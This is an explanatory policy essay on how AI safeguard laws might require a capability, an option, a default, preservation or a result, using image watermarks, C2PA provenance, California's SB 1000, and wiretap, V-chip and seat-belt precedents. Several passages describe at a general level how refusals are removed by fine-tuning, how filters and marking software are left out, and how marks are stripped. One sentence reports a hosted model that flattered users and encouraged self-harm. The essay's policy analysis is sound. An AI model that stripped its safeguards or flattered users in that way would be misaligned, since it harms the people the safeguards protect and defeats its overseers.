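# AI safeguard laws: requiring the capability to comply versus requiring compliance

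## Safeguards and the people who can remove them

AI safeguard laws require AI developers to include features that prevent or reveal harmful uses. Such a feature might be a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon, a filter that blocks abusive images, or a hidden mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. Some laws require the developer only to build or offer the feature, while others require someone to ensure that it works, even after other people have handled the system or its output. These requirements differ greatly in practice because many safeguards are easy to remove, and they are seldom removed by the people who built them.

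### One picture, several hands

Suppose a developer trains an image model and runs it on its own servers, and a small company licenses the model for a design app. A customer asks the app for a photograph of a flooded high street. The developer's servers generate the picture, attach a signed record of its origin and add an invisible watermark before sending the file to the app. The app shrinks the file and saves it in another format. The customer posts it to a social platform, which compresses it again. A stranger sees the post, wonders whether the flood happened, and finds no label on the picture and no record in the file. The watermark may have survived in the pixels, but this platform does not check for it.

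Provenance records can be lost without anyone trying to hide anything. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that destroy them. When The Washington Post posted one AI-generated video to eight platforms, none of them kept its record, according to the AI Incident Database. Labels can be more reliable. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* summarises a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, though many gaps remained elsewhere.

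Under California's statute on this subject, as it stands in December 2026, probably no one broke a duty. The latest amendment, SB 1000 (text published by the news organisation CalMatters, 2026), requires the developer to put a hidden disclosure in each image its system creates "to the extent it is technically feasible", and this developer did so. A prosecutor could argue that the disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the feasibility wording covers that requirement too. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) regard that kind of permanence as beyond current technology.

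If the company behind the app had altered the model so that it no longer complied, the developer would have had 72 hours to react after finding out, though the statute expressly frees the developer from any duty to look. But the app altered only a file, so that clause may not apply. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) bars platforms from knowingly stripping such records, but only from 1 January 2027. The act places no duty on the customer. As far as the stranger can tell, the mark has failed, yet it's possible that no one has broken the law.

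### Who can change what

Six kinds of party can stand between a model and the person who sees its output, and each controls a different part of the system.

| Party | Who it is | What it can technically change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, or provider | The organisation that trains the model and makes it available | Training, filters and marking software before release; afterwards, only the copies it runs itself |
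| Licensee | A company with permission to build on the model, such as the maker of the app | Instructions, settings and the files that come back; the model too, if it has the weights or a way to train them |
| Deployer | In EU law, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a newspaper that illustrates articles with the app | Which optional features to switch on, and whether published files keep their marks |
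| Hosting site | A website, such as Hugging Face, from which people download models | Which models and altered versions it offers |
| Platform | A social network, search engine or messaging service that distributes content | File format, compression, metadata, and the labels that viewers see |
| User | The person who makes, edits or shares the output | The output; with a downloaded model, the whole system |

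A company may hold more than one of these roles, and successive companies may hold the same role. The terms for these roles also vary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that EU law distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on those models, and deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the business that adapts a model to a specific purpose. In California, that business would often be a licensee.

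Knowledge and control tend to be at opposite ends of this chain. The user understands best what the system is for, but may not know about faults that someone found earlier in the chain. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the same problem between companies. A firm that modifies a model may lack the information to judge how its changes have affected the model's safety, and the original developer cannot foresee every change that thousands of such firms will make.

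Even a simple mark depends on cooperation from the companies that use or distribute the model. OpenAI adds a signed record and a watermark to images that business customers generate through its programming interface, and advises them to preserve the record and to test sample files after editing and publishing. Customers can ignore this advice. For OpenAI models offered through Microsoft's Azure cloud, watermark coverage varies with the model and the type of content.

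### Where a safeguard sits

A safeguard can sit in the model's parameters, in the software around the model, or in the output.

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. To make a model refuse dangerous requests, the developer trains it on examples of those requests paired with suitable replies, which adjusts the weights until the model tends to decline. A refusal to explain nerve gas, for example, is stored in the weights rather than written as a rule in the code. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusal, and removing it permanently requires changing the weights.

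Filters are programs outside the model that screen requests before they reach it or check answers before the user sees them. A hosted service can use both kinds effectively, but a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

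The code that writes provenance marks also usually sits outside the model. Google's SynthID marks a finished image with a separate program. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) chose this design in *SynthID-Image* because it works with any image generator, but anyone who holds a generator's weights can run it without the marking program. OpenAI's text watermark works while the model is writing. A secret key slightly shifts the odds among possible next words, and a detector with the same key later looks for the pattern. This shifting also happens in software outside the weights.

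The software writes the mark into the output, and the mark then travels with the file. The mark can fail because somebody stops the software from writing it or because somebody damages it later. These will often be different people with different legal duties.

### How a signed record and a watermark work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains an open standard for signed records called Content Credentials. According to C2PA, the software that creates a picture records statements about it, such as when it was made, with which tools, and whether AI was involved. The software also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the picture does. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a code known only to the signer, and usually embeds the result in the file. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks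 the signature against the signer's public key. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. But if someone deletes the record, the file looks just like one that never had a record. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it again through a watermark or a fingerprint, an identifier that software computes from the content. An intact record shows who signed the file and that nothing has changed since, but not whether the picture is true.

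A watermark changes the content itself. A program called an encoder alters the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching decoder can recognise. Because the pattern is in the picture, it can survive a screenshot that would leave the metadata behind. It carries much less information than metadata, and often holds only a reference number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off among picture quality, robustness and the amount of data in the mark, in which a strong mark with plenty of data is easy to make only if it can be visible. Detecting a watermark is statistical, unlike checking a signature, which gives a plain pass or fail. The operator has to set a detection threshold, and in their comparison of methods Gowal and colleagues set it so that one unmarked image in a thousand would trigger a false alarm.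 A heavily edited marked image can fall below the threshold and pass as unmarked. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google had by then applied the system to more than ten billion images and video frames.

Each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, so OpenAI uses both on its images. When its public checking tool detects neither, the result is inconclusive about where the image came from.

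### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as a few thousand medical notes in a hospital's house style, and runs them through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning lets people with far smaller budgets adapt such a model, for example to legal drafting or a minority language.

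Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's refusals. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a later developer that overrides the training. The override may be deliberate or accidental. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, and they report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this kind of fine-tuning, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 training examples can undo such defences.

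### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a developer can do about this depends on where the weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send their requests to those servers. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, add a filter quickly or withdraw the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can remove its refusals, but the altered copy stays on a service that the developer can monitor and shut off.

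An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot centrally monitor how people use it or recall it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because a corrected version would have reached only those who chose to install it. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has kept.

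Open release has benefits that a closed service cannot easily match. Researchers can study the model directly, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open models distribute power and reduce single points of failure. It also says that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights were closed.

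If the app company in the flooded-street example had downloaded an open-weight image model, the marking software would have run on the company's own machines, or not at all. The developer would never have seen the picture and might not have known that the company existed. California's duty to act covers only an "identifiable" licensee whose breach the developer knows about. One of the responses it allows is ending the licence, which would not delete the weights from computers that already had them.

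### Possible, or lasting

California has already changed the wording of its law. The version that took effect in August 2026 required developers to bind licensees by contract to maintain "the system's capability" to include a hidden disclosure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). Under the text that replaced it on 30 September, the test is whether a modified system still complies with the act. While the bill was pending, the industry association TechNet complained that the bill put "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers".

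That complaint has some merit. A developer can build a marking function or train a model to refuse, but it cannot supervise every company that later modifies or uses the model, and with open weights it cannot know how many there are. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that risk management suffers when the law separates responsibility from practical control. But it also supports the other side, arguing that restrictions on prohibited content work more reliably when they are built into the model than when each later developer has to add them again. And a marking function that nobody uses does not help the stranger looking at the flood. Should the law require the developer only to provide a safeguard, or also to ensure that it stays in place?

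## Five kinds of legal duty, from capability to result

Five kinds of duty cover most of the range between requiring a developer to provide a safeguard and requiring someone to make sure that it lasts. Statutes seldom use the names used here, and one act may impose several of the duties on different people. The differences are easiest to see when all five apply to the same safeguard, such as the hidden mark on the picture of the flooded street.

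| Duty | Model clause | What breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "The provider shall build and keep in the system a function that can put a hidden mark in each image." | The function is missing or does not work |
| Option | "The provider shall offer every user the choice of putting a hidden mark in each image." | Users do not get the choice |
| Default | "The provider shall supply the system with hidden marking switched on, and may let users switch it off." | Marking is off when the user receives the system |
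| Preservation | "No one who later handles the system or its images shall remove or disable the hidden mark or the function that makes it." | A later handler strips the mark or disables the function |
| Result | "The provider shall ensure that every image the system generates carries a hidden mark." | An image comes out without a mark |

A provider complies with a capability duty if its system has a marking function that would work when run, even if nobody ever runs it. An option duty requires the provider to let the user choose whether to run the function. A provider that lets only its own engineers switch it on satisfies a capability duty but breaks an option duty. A default duty requires marking to be on when the user receives the system. The user can still turn it off, so the duty's effect depends on how many users do.

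A preservation duty binds people who handle an image later. They must not tamper with its safeguard but need not add one, so a platform that receives an unmarked image can pass it on. A result duty requires every image to be marked, so a single unmarked image is a breach, however good the marking software is and however hard the provider tried.

Only some of the five duties build on others. Option and default duties presuppose a working function. But a result duty conflicts with an option duty, because a user who can switch marking off can produce an unmarked image. A result duty that applies only as the image leaves the system also does not include preservation, because a platform can later remove the marks even if the provider marked every image. A legislature that wants marks to reach viewers needs both a result duty and a preservation duty, or a result duty that applies at the viewer's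 end.

### Actor, moment, feasibility and knowledge

After choosing a kind of duty, lawmakers must still decide who owes it, when it applies, whether it is limited to what is technically possible, and whether it binds people who do not know of a breach. American vehicle law is a useful comparison because cars, like AI models, pass between many parties after they leave their maker.

The Clean Air Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, prohibits removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls. Until 1990, the ban on doing this after sale covered manufacturers, dealers, repairers, other vehicle businesses and fleet operators, but not private owners. Congress then extended it to "any person". The parallel rule for safety equipment, the U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), covers manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but not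 owners. A preservation duty for AI that covered licensees and platforms but not users would have the same gap. That gap would matter more for open-weight models, because their users can change everything.

The moment matters because a safeguard can work during a test and fail in use. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by the regulation scholars Coglianese and Nash, describes how Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to meet the American emissions standard in the laboratory and then change mode on the road, where they polluted at more than 40 times the permitted level. Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. An AI safeguard can fail in use without any cheating, because a model may refuse dangerous requests on the day of release and stop refusing after a customer fine-tunes it. American noise law covers the period of use unusually thoroughly. The U.S.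 Code's *Prohibited acts* (2004) bars anyone from disabling a product's noise controls before sale or "while it is in use", except for maintenance, repair or replacement. It also bars anyone from using the product afterwards, even if someone else disabled the controls.

A feasibility qualifier, such as "to the extent technically feasible", limits a duty to what current technology allows. Some regulators instead work out in advance what firms can achieve and write that level into the rule. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) distinguishes this practice from setting the level by how much risk is acceptable. Under a qualifier, the provider first judges what is feasible, and a court may judge it again years later. The duty tightens automatically as technology improves, which is an advantage when methods change every few months. But it's hard to know what the duty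 requires at any given time. For example, it's unclear whether a mark is feasible if only the best-funded laboratory can make it, or if it visibly spoils the picture.

Much then depends on who has to prove what was technically possible. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, lists the burden of proving compliance among the features that make apparently similar rules work differently. If a prosecutor must show that a tougher watermark was possible, a developer with better technical information has a considerable advantage. If the developer must show that it was impossible, the developer has to disclose that information.

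A knowledge condition limits a duty to people who know of the breach. One paragraph of the Clean Air Act treats knowledge in three ways. Before a car is sold, the ban on disabling its emission controls has no knowledge condition. After the sale, the ban applies only to people who act "knowingly". Sellers of parts that defeat the controls are liable if they know or should know what the parts are for, so they cannot avoid liability just by not asking. California's duty on AI developers to act against a licensee's breach is more lenient than the rule for parts sellers, since it begins only when the developer actually knows of the breach.

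Automation makes knowledge harder to establish. A platform's engineers may know that their software deletes metadata from every upload, while no one at the company knows that a particular picture had a provenance record. If a statute uses only the word "knowingly," a court has to decide whether the platform stripped that record knowingly.

### Design standards, performance standards and plans

Regulation theory has a well-known, similar-looking distinction between performance standards and design standards. At a workshop summarised by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, officials and researchers agreed that a performance standard specifies an outcome and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A design standard specifies how to comply. For plants growing beside a railway, "do not let them become a fire hazard" is a loose performance standard, and "keep them at least three feet from the track" is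 a tight one. An order to mow every June would be a design standard. The participants saw the two types as ends of a spectrum, and many rules combine them.

A result duty usually resembles a performance standard, but a capability duty need not be a design standard. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of a rule that aircraft must have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. Like a capability duty, this rule concerns what the aircraft can do, but the manufacturer chooses the engine. A marking law could likewise require a function that can produce compression-resistant marks without specifying the method.

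A result duty can force providers to use a particular design. If only one known watermark were good enough to meet the duty, every provider would have to use it. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the White House budget office's view that it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call a rule a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it.

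Preservation and option duties fit poorly into the older scheme. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese sorts rules by whether they require means or ends, and counts an order to "take or avoid an action" as means. This puts a preservation duty in the same category as detailed technical specifications, though they have little in common. An option duty requires a specific feature, but the user chooses the outcome.

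*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) adds a type of rule that requires a firm to plan, which neither standard does. American meat processors, for example, must identify the points where food could become contaminated, set their own limits for each point, monitor them and correct failures. An AI law of this type might require a provider to plan how to keep marks intact as content passes through its customers' software, which none of the five duties requires.

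Planning duties can share the main weakness of capability duties. A Massachusetts law described by Coglianese and Lazer requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but not to follow those plans. The hope is that firms will find worthwhile savings when they have to study their own operations. A law that requires a marking function but doesn't require anyone to use it rests on a similar hope.

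Coglianese and Lazer also suggest that design rules work best when firms are alike and their technology is stable, performance rules when the government can measure outcomes cheaply, and planning rules when neither condition holds. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) put AI in general in this last group because its uses are so varied and change so fast. They make an exception for narrow tasks such as braking, since a car's AI-assisted brakes could still undergo the ordinary brake test.

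Marking images seems closer to braking than to conversation, because an inspector can generate a thousand pictures and count the marks. A result duty is harder to test for refusals, since nobody can list every dangerous request that a chatbot ought to refuse. Marks also become harder to test for once the files have spread. The Regulatory Review describes a similar problem with emissions limits that would need continuous monitoring of hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes. Inspectors would have even less access to pictures on private messaging services.

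Most of this is theory. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of standards and found none. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still called the case for performance standards "largely theoretical and conjectural".

### Obligations of means and obligations of result

Lawyers in civil-law countries, such as France and Belgium, distinguish obligations of result from obligations of means. A person who owes an obligation of result must deliver a particular outcome, while a person who owes an obligation of means must make a proper effort. OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean, equates the obligation of means with the common-law duty of best efforts. Belgium's new code of obligations, in force since 2023, includes both types, according to Van Loock's *Livre 5. Droit des obligations*. French courts developed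 the distinction, and course material from the Université d'Orléans notes that the 2016 reform of French contract law did not write it into the code.

The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, draw the same distinction. Under the text in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a party that owes a specific result "is bound to achieve that result", while a party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. A draft commentary by Fontaine, in *Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, gives the example of a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and breaks that promise by making 13,000. A distributor who promised only best efforts to expand sales would have to advertise, visit customers and provide good service, but would not have to reach a particular number.

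For unclear contracts, the Principles as given by UNILEX list four factors to consider: the contract's wording, its price and other terms, the normal risk of failure, and the other party's influence over performance. Fontaine illustrates risk with a space agency that agrees to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed. The customer cannot expect a guarantee, so the agency owes only the diligence that such launches require, "considering the present state of technology". He illustrates influence with a company that trains another firm's engineers to use a new chemical process. The company cannot promise that the engineers will master the process, because they may be incompetent or not turn up.

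A developer could use both examples in its defence, because watermarks sometimes fail and their survival depends on what licensees and platforms do. But in Fontaine's cases the customer knows the risk, can negotiate a price for it, and suffers from its own failure to cooperate. The stranger looking at the flooded street agreed to nothing and has no influence over the watermark. A legislature might reasonably give that person more protection than a contract would give the satellite's owner.

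The civil-law distinction between obligations of means and obligations of result concerns how strictly someone answers for a task, whereas the five duties concern what the task is. A capability duty is normally an obligation of result, because the provider must have a working function and an honest but failed attempt to build one is no excuse. A feasibility qualifier brings a result duty closer to an obligation of means. The word "means" can also cause confusion, because in regulation theory a rule about means prescribes exactly what a firm must do, while in contract law an obligation of means lets the firm choose its methods but requires it to be diligent.

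### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot ships with its content filter switched off, but users can turn it on with a clearly labelled setting. The provider has met a capability duty and an option duty but broken a default duty. It will also break a result duty once the chatbot answers something the filter should have blocked. If the setting is in an undocumented configuration file, the provider probably fails the option duty too, because users wouldn't know they had a choice.

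A licensee may keep the marking code in its app but set up the app so that it never runs the code. This satisfies a capability duty as defined here, because the code is intact and the licensee could activate it with a small change. It breaches a result duty as soon as the app generates its first picture. Whether it breaches a preservation duty depends on the verb used in the duty. A ban on removing the function might not cover this licensee, but the words "remove or render inoperative", which the Clean Air Act uses for emission controls, probably would. If the licensee has also changed the app so that the code would crash when run, the app no longer has the capability either.

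A mark that no available tool can read is a harder case. Every image carries it, so the provider has complied with the model clause for a result duty. But a safeguard is supposed to prevent or reveal harmful use, and this one reveals nothing. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) warns that firms may "teach to the test", meeting the letter of a standard in the way that suits them best. A better clause would require a mark that a freely available detector can read. If only the provider has a detector, the mark operates for the provider, and the law has to specify whether that is enough.

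A "guarantee" that every image will carry a permanent mark, so far as this is technically feasible, is a result duty with a feasibility qualifier, despite its name. The provider must deliver the mark if a reliable method exists, and otherwise owes at most the best mark that current methods allow. The qualifier may apply separately to different promises in the same sentence. For example, putting a mark in a new image is easy, so the provider has no excuse for leaving it out, but making that mark permanent may be impossible. If so, the word "permanent" adds little to the duty until the technology changes.

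### How many marks reach a viewer

Some arithmetic shows how much each duty can contribute. Let C be the share of AI-generated images that reach a viewer with a readable mark. Then

C = e × u × s × r

Here e is the share of images that come from systems with a marking function, so a popular app counts for more than a rarely used one. Then u is the share of those images made with the function on, s is the share of marked images whose marks survive handling, and r is the share of those that viewers see in places that read the marks. Each share is conditional on the one before, so they can be multiplied.

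As an invented example, if 90% of images come from systems with the function, users switch it on for 20% of those, 30% of the marks survive, and half of the surviving marks appear on platforms that read them, then C = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.027, or 2.7%. The table changes some of these figures and holds the rest constant.

| Invented scenario | e | u | s | r | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
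| Every system has the function | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| Survival rises to 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.1% |
| Marking is on by default, and stays on for 95% of images | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12.8% |
| Every image leaves its system with a mark | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15.0% |
| Marking is on for 95% of images, and survival is 90% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 38.5% |

A capability duty secures e. With these figures, even perfect compliance raises C by only 0.3 percentage points, because most systems already have the function and few people use it. An option duty also secures e and lets users choose whether to raise u. A default duty sets u at 100% on delivery, and users can then lower it.

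How well a safeguard works depends partly on how annoying it is. American regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines, and The Regulatory Review recounts that many adults found them so hard to open that they left them open. Users could likewise turn off a filter that blocks harmless questions.

A preservation duty acts on s. A result duty that applies when the image leaves the system fixes both e and u, but on these figures 85% of images would still reach viewers without a readable mark. The provider cannot guarantee r when it generates the image. That requires either a further duty on platforms to read marks and show what they find, or a detector that viewers can use themselves. If every platform read the marks in the last scenario, C would double to 77%.

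### The people who opt out

Even a high value of C can be misleading, because it is an average over all images. Most people who make AI images have no reason to hide that they used AI, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph will look for a way around the mark.

Suppose people make 1,000 images with systems that mark by default. Ordinary users make 950 and leave marking on, while deceivers make the other 50 and always turn it off. Across all the images, u averages 0.95, the same value as in the scenario where C reaches 38.5%. But for the deceivers' 50 images, which worry regulators most, both u and C are zero.

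If the provider removes the off switch, deceivers can still move to a system with no marking function, such as an open-weight model run without the marking software. They can also remove the mark afterwards, or post the picture where nobody checks for it. A preservation duty on users would make removing the mark unlawful, but the authorities would have to find people who are trying to avoid detection. Some deceivers, however, will forget the setting or never learn that the mark exists, so the true figure for deceptive images probably lies between zero and the average.

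The average is a better guide to accidental confusion. The customer who made the flooded-street picture did not intend to deceive anyone, and ordinary file handling removed the record. A default duty and a preservation duty would help in such cases, which may well be far more common than deliberate fraud.

Self-selection matters even more for refusals. Most users never ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so keeping the refusal in place for 99% of users is weak evidence of safety. The useful figure is the share of dangerous requests that are refused. The people who make those requests have the strongest motive to switch to a model that doesn't refuse them or to remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

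## Earlier laws that required a capability: wiretaps, television blocking and seat belts

The percentages above are invented, but there are real ones for some older laws. Since the 1960s the United States has required carmakers to install seat belts, telephone companies to build networks that police can tap, and television makers to fit a device that can block violent programmes. All three laws began by requiring a capability and left its use to someone else. Whether that was enough seems to have depended largely on who was supposed to use it.

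### Wiretaps

The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) comes close to a pure capability duty. Section 103 requires a telephone carrier to ensure that its equipment is "capable of" four things. Once the government has a court order or other lawful authorisation, the carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them. It must also be able to supply call-identifying information, such as the number dialled, if that is reasonably available. It must be able to deliver both in a format that the government can send to a site away from the carrier's premises. Finally, it must be able to do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications that the order does not cover.

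A carrier complies if its equipment can do these things, even if no court ever sends it an order. Under section 105, an interception inside the carrier's switching premises can begin only with lawful authorisation and the deliberate intervention of one of the carrier's employees. A result duty would make no sense here, because the privacy clauses are meant to prevent a network from intercepting every call.

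A capability duty suits wiretapping because the state activates the function. The state needs wiretaps only occasionally, knows when it needs them, and employs people whose job is to request them. The person under surveillance doesn't have to cooperate and ideally doesn't know about the tap.

That person can still defeat the tap by encrypting the call. Under the U.S. Code, a carrier is not responsible for decrypting a customer's communication, or for ensuring that the government can, "unless the encryption was provided by the carrier" and the carrier has the information needed to decrypt it. A carrier that supplies encryption but never holds the keys therefore has no duty to decrypt. Congress accepted that some lawful taps would produce nothing readable. It also exempted "information services", a category that includes electronic messaging.

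Within those limits, CALEA specifies what carriers' systems must be able to do and lets industry decide how. It doesn't let police demand a particular design or veto a new feature. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, but carriers must still meet the requirements if no standard exists. The feasibility wording is also stricter than "to the extent technically feasible". A court may order compliance only if available technology makes it reasonably achievable, or would have done "if timely action had been taken", so a carrier can't avoid an order by delaying the work until it becomes impossible.

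The act divides the cost between the carriers and the government. For equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995, the government had to pay for the changes or wait until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded the equipment. Congress authorised $500 million for the purpose. Carriers generally pay to make newer equipment comply. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable, the government can pay the extra cost, and if the government declines, the carrier counts as compliant. The act also requires manufacturers to supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

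It's harder to say how well the taps worked, because the reports CALEA requires cover payments and the equipment brought into compliance, but not how often authorised interceptions succeeded. The argument that the duty suited its purpose is therefore based on the law's design rather than on outcome data.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers resembles a carrier in that the government can identify it and it keeps control of its equipment. But police ask for a wiretap after they suspect someone, whereas a provenance mark is useful only if the marking software was already running when the picture was made, before anyone had reason to doubt it. A refusal likewise has to work when the dangerous request arrives, so neither safeguard can wait for an official to switch it on.

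### The V-chip

The owner of a television decides whether to activate its V-chip. Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, reproduced in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, requires every television with a screen of 13 inches or more to include a feature that lets viewers block all programmes with a given rating. Broadcasters transmit a rating with each programme, and the set compares it with the ratings a parent has chosen to block after entering a password. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*, blocking means muting the sound, making the picture black or indecipherable, and removing the captions. The rule applied to half of manufacturers' models from July 1999 and to all new sets from January 2000.

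This is an option duty because the parent decides whether to block anything. Under the regulation, a new set should not block unrated programmes by default. Free speech was one reason for this caution. Congress described the device as "nonintrusive and narrowly tailored", and the FCC later observed that blocking chosen by viewers burdens protected speech less than other remedies, according to Figliola's report for Congress, *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011).

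Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001*, a telephone survey of 800 parents in May and June 2001, found that 40% had bought a television since January 2000 and so presumably owned a V-chip. Of those owners, 53% didn't know they had one, 30% knew but had never used it, and 17% had used it. In the earlier formula, e was 0.40 and u was 0.17, so about 7% of all parents had used the device.

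More than four in five of these parents were concerned about sex and violence on television, and 56% had used the programme ratings to guide their choices. Parents without a V-chip were asked whether they would use one, and 61% said yes. But the 655 who answered were everyone in the sample except the 145 who knew they had the device, so many of those who said they would use a V-chip must already have had one. People's answers about a hypothetical safety setting are probably a poor guide to what they will do with a real one.

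Some parents had reasons other than ignorance for not using the V-chip. Of the 92 who knew about theirs and had never programmed it, half said an adult was usually nearby when the children watched, and a quarter trusted the children to choose. Only 2% thought the children would find a way around it. If those answers are honest, some of the non-use was harmless, and legally requiring these families to use the device would have achieved little.

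An experiment in Philadelphia tested how families used the V-chip when all of them had one. Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*, gave new televisions to 110 families with children aged 7 to 10 and followed them from November 1999 to November 2000, concealing the purpose of the study. They taught the mothers in 58 randomly chosen families how to program the V-chip and what the ratings meant, and showed the other 52 families only where the parental controls were.

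After a year, 77 of the 110 families had never tried the V-chip. Another 24 had tried it but no longer had it on, including ten who could not get it to work. The other nine, or 8%, had it on. Training helped a little. Among trained families, 36% tried the device, compared with 23% of the others, and 10% had it on at the end, compared with 6%, a difference of only about three families in groups this small.

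The design of the device explains part of this. To program it, a parent had to work through at least five menus, which disappeared if the parent was too slow, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed the last step and did not realise that they had blocked nothing. More than a third of the families said their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them that it could.

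Jordan and Woodard then tried something closer to a default. They visited 28 of the families, programmed the V-chip to the parents' wishes and asked them to leave it on for a month. Mothers gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, and 16 said they were very likely to keep using it. Most had blocked only the ratings for teenagers and adults, so the children's favourite programmes usually stayed available. This suggests that setup was a bigger obstacle than dislike of the result. But the families had agreed to keep the V-chip on, and the researchers asked whether they intended to keep using it rather than returning a year later to see if they had.

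Use of the V-chip rose somewhat in the next few years and then seems to have stalled. Figliola reports that 15% of parents had used the device, including 42% of those who knew they had one. She dates these figures to 2007 in one passage, but they come from Kaiser's 2004 survey, which she cites elsewhere as the source of the 42%. Nearly 20 years after the act, Vaala, Bleakley and colleagues surveyed 1,431 parents of children aged 2 to 17. They found that 81% knew about the ratings and that only 16% of those parents had ever used the V-chip, or about 13% of the whole sample. Use was still low even though manufacturers had been putting the device in almost every new television for well over a decade and most homes had one.

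The FCC concluded in 2007 that the V-chip had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent television. Two years later, FCC Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn was still asking, in a statement, why parents had not widely adopted such tools.

Manufacturers paid to build the V-chip, or passed the expense on to buyers, but the demand on parents' time probably mattered most. The child it protected could not switch the V-chip off without the password, but could watch a television in another room. Families in the follow-up study owned four televisions on average, and mothers pointed out that a determined child could find one without a V-chip.

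An AI filter that a parent sets for a child is fairly similar to television blocking. Provenance marks differ because the person choosing whether to mark a picture may be the one viewers need protection from.

### The ignition interlock

Seat-belt regulation also began by requiring a capability. According to Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the first version of Standard 208, issued in 1967, required belts in all cars. Too few people wore them, so the Department of Transportation began to look at "passive restraints", which protect people without any action by them. The two types were airbags and automatic belts that attach to the inside of the door and fall into place when the occupant gets in.

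In 1972 the department required passive restraints for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. For the two years before that, manufacturers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the belts were connected, and most did. This came close to a result duty, because the law no longer relied on drivers to remember their belts.

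Drivers strongly disliked the interlock. In 1974 Congress amended the law so that no safety standard could require an interlock or a continuous warning buzzer, or accept either as a way to comply. White's opinion includes no figure for belt use in the interlock cars, so it is hard to tell how much safety Congress gave up.

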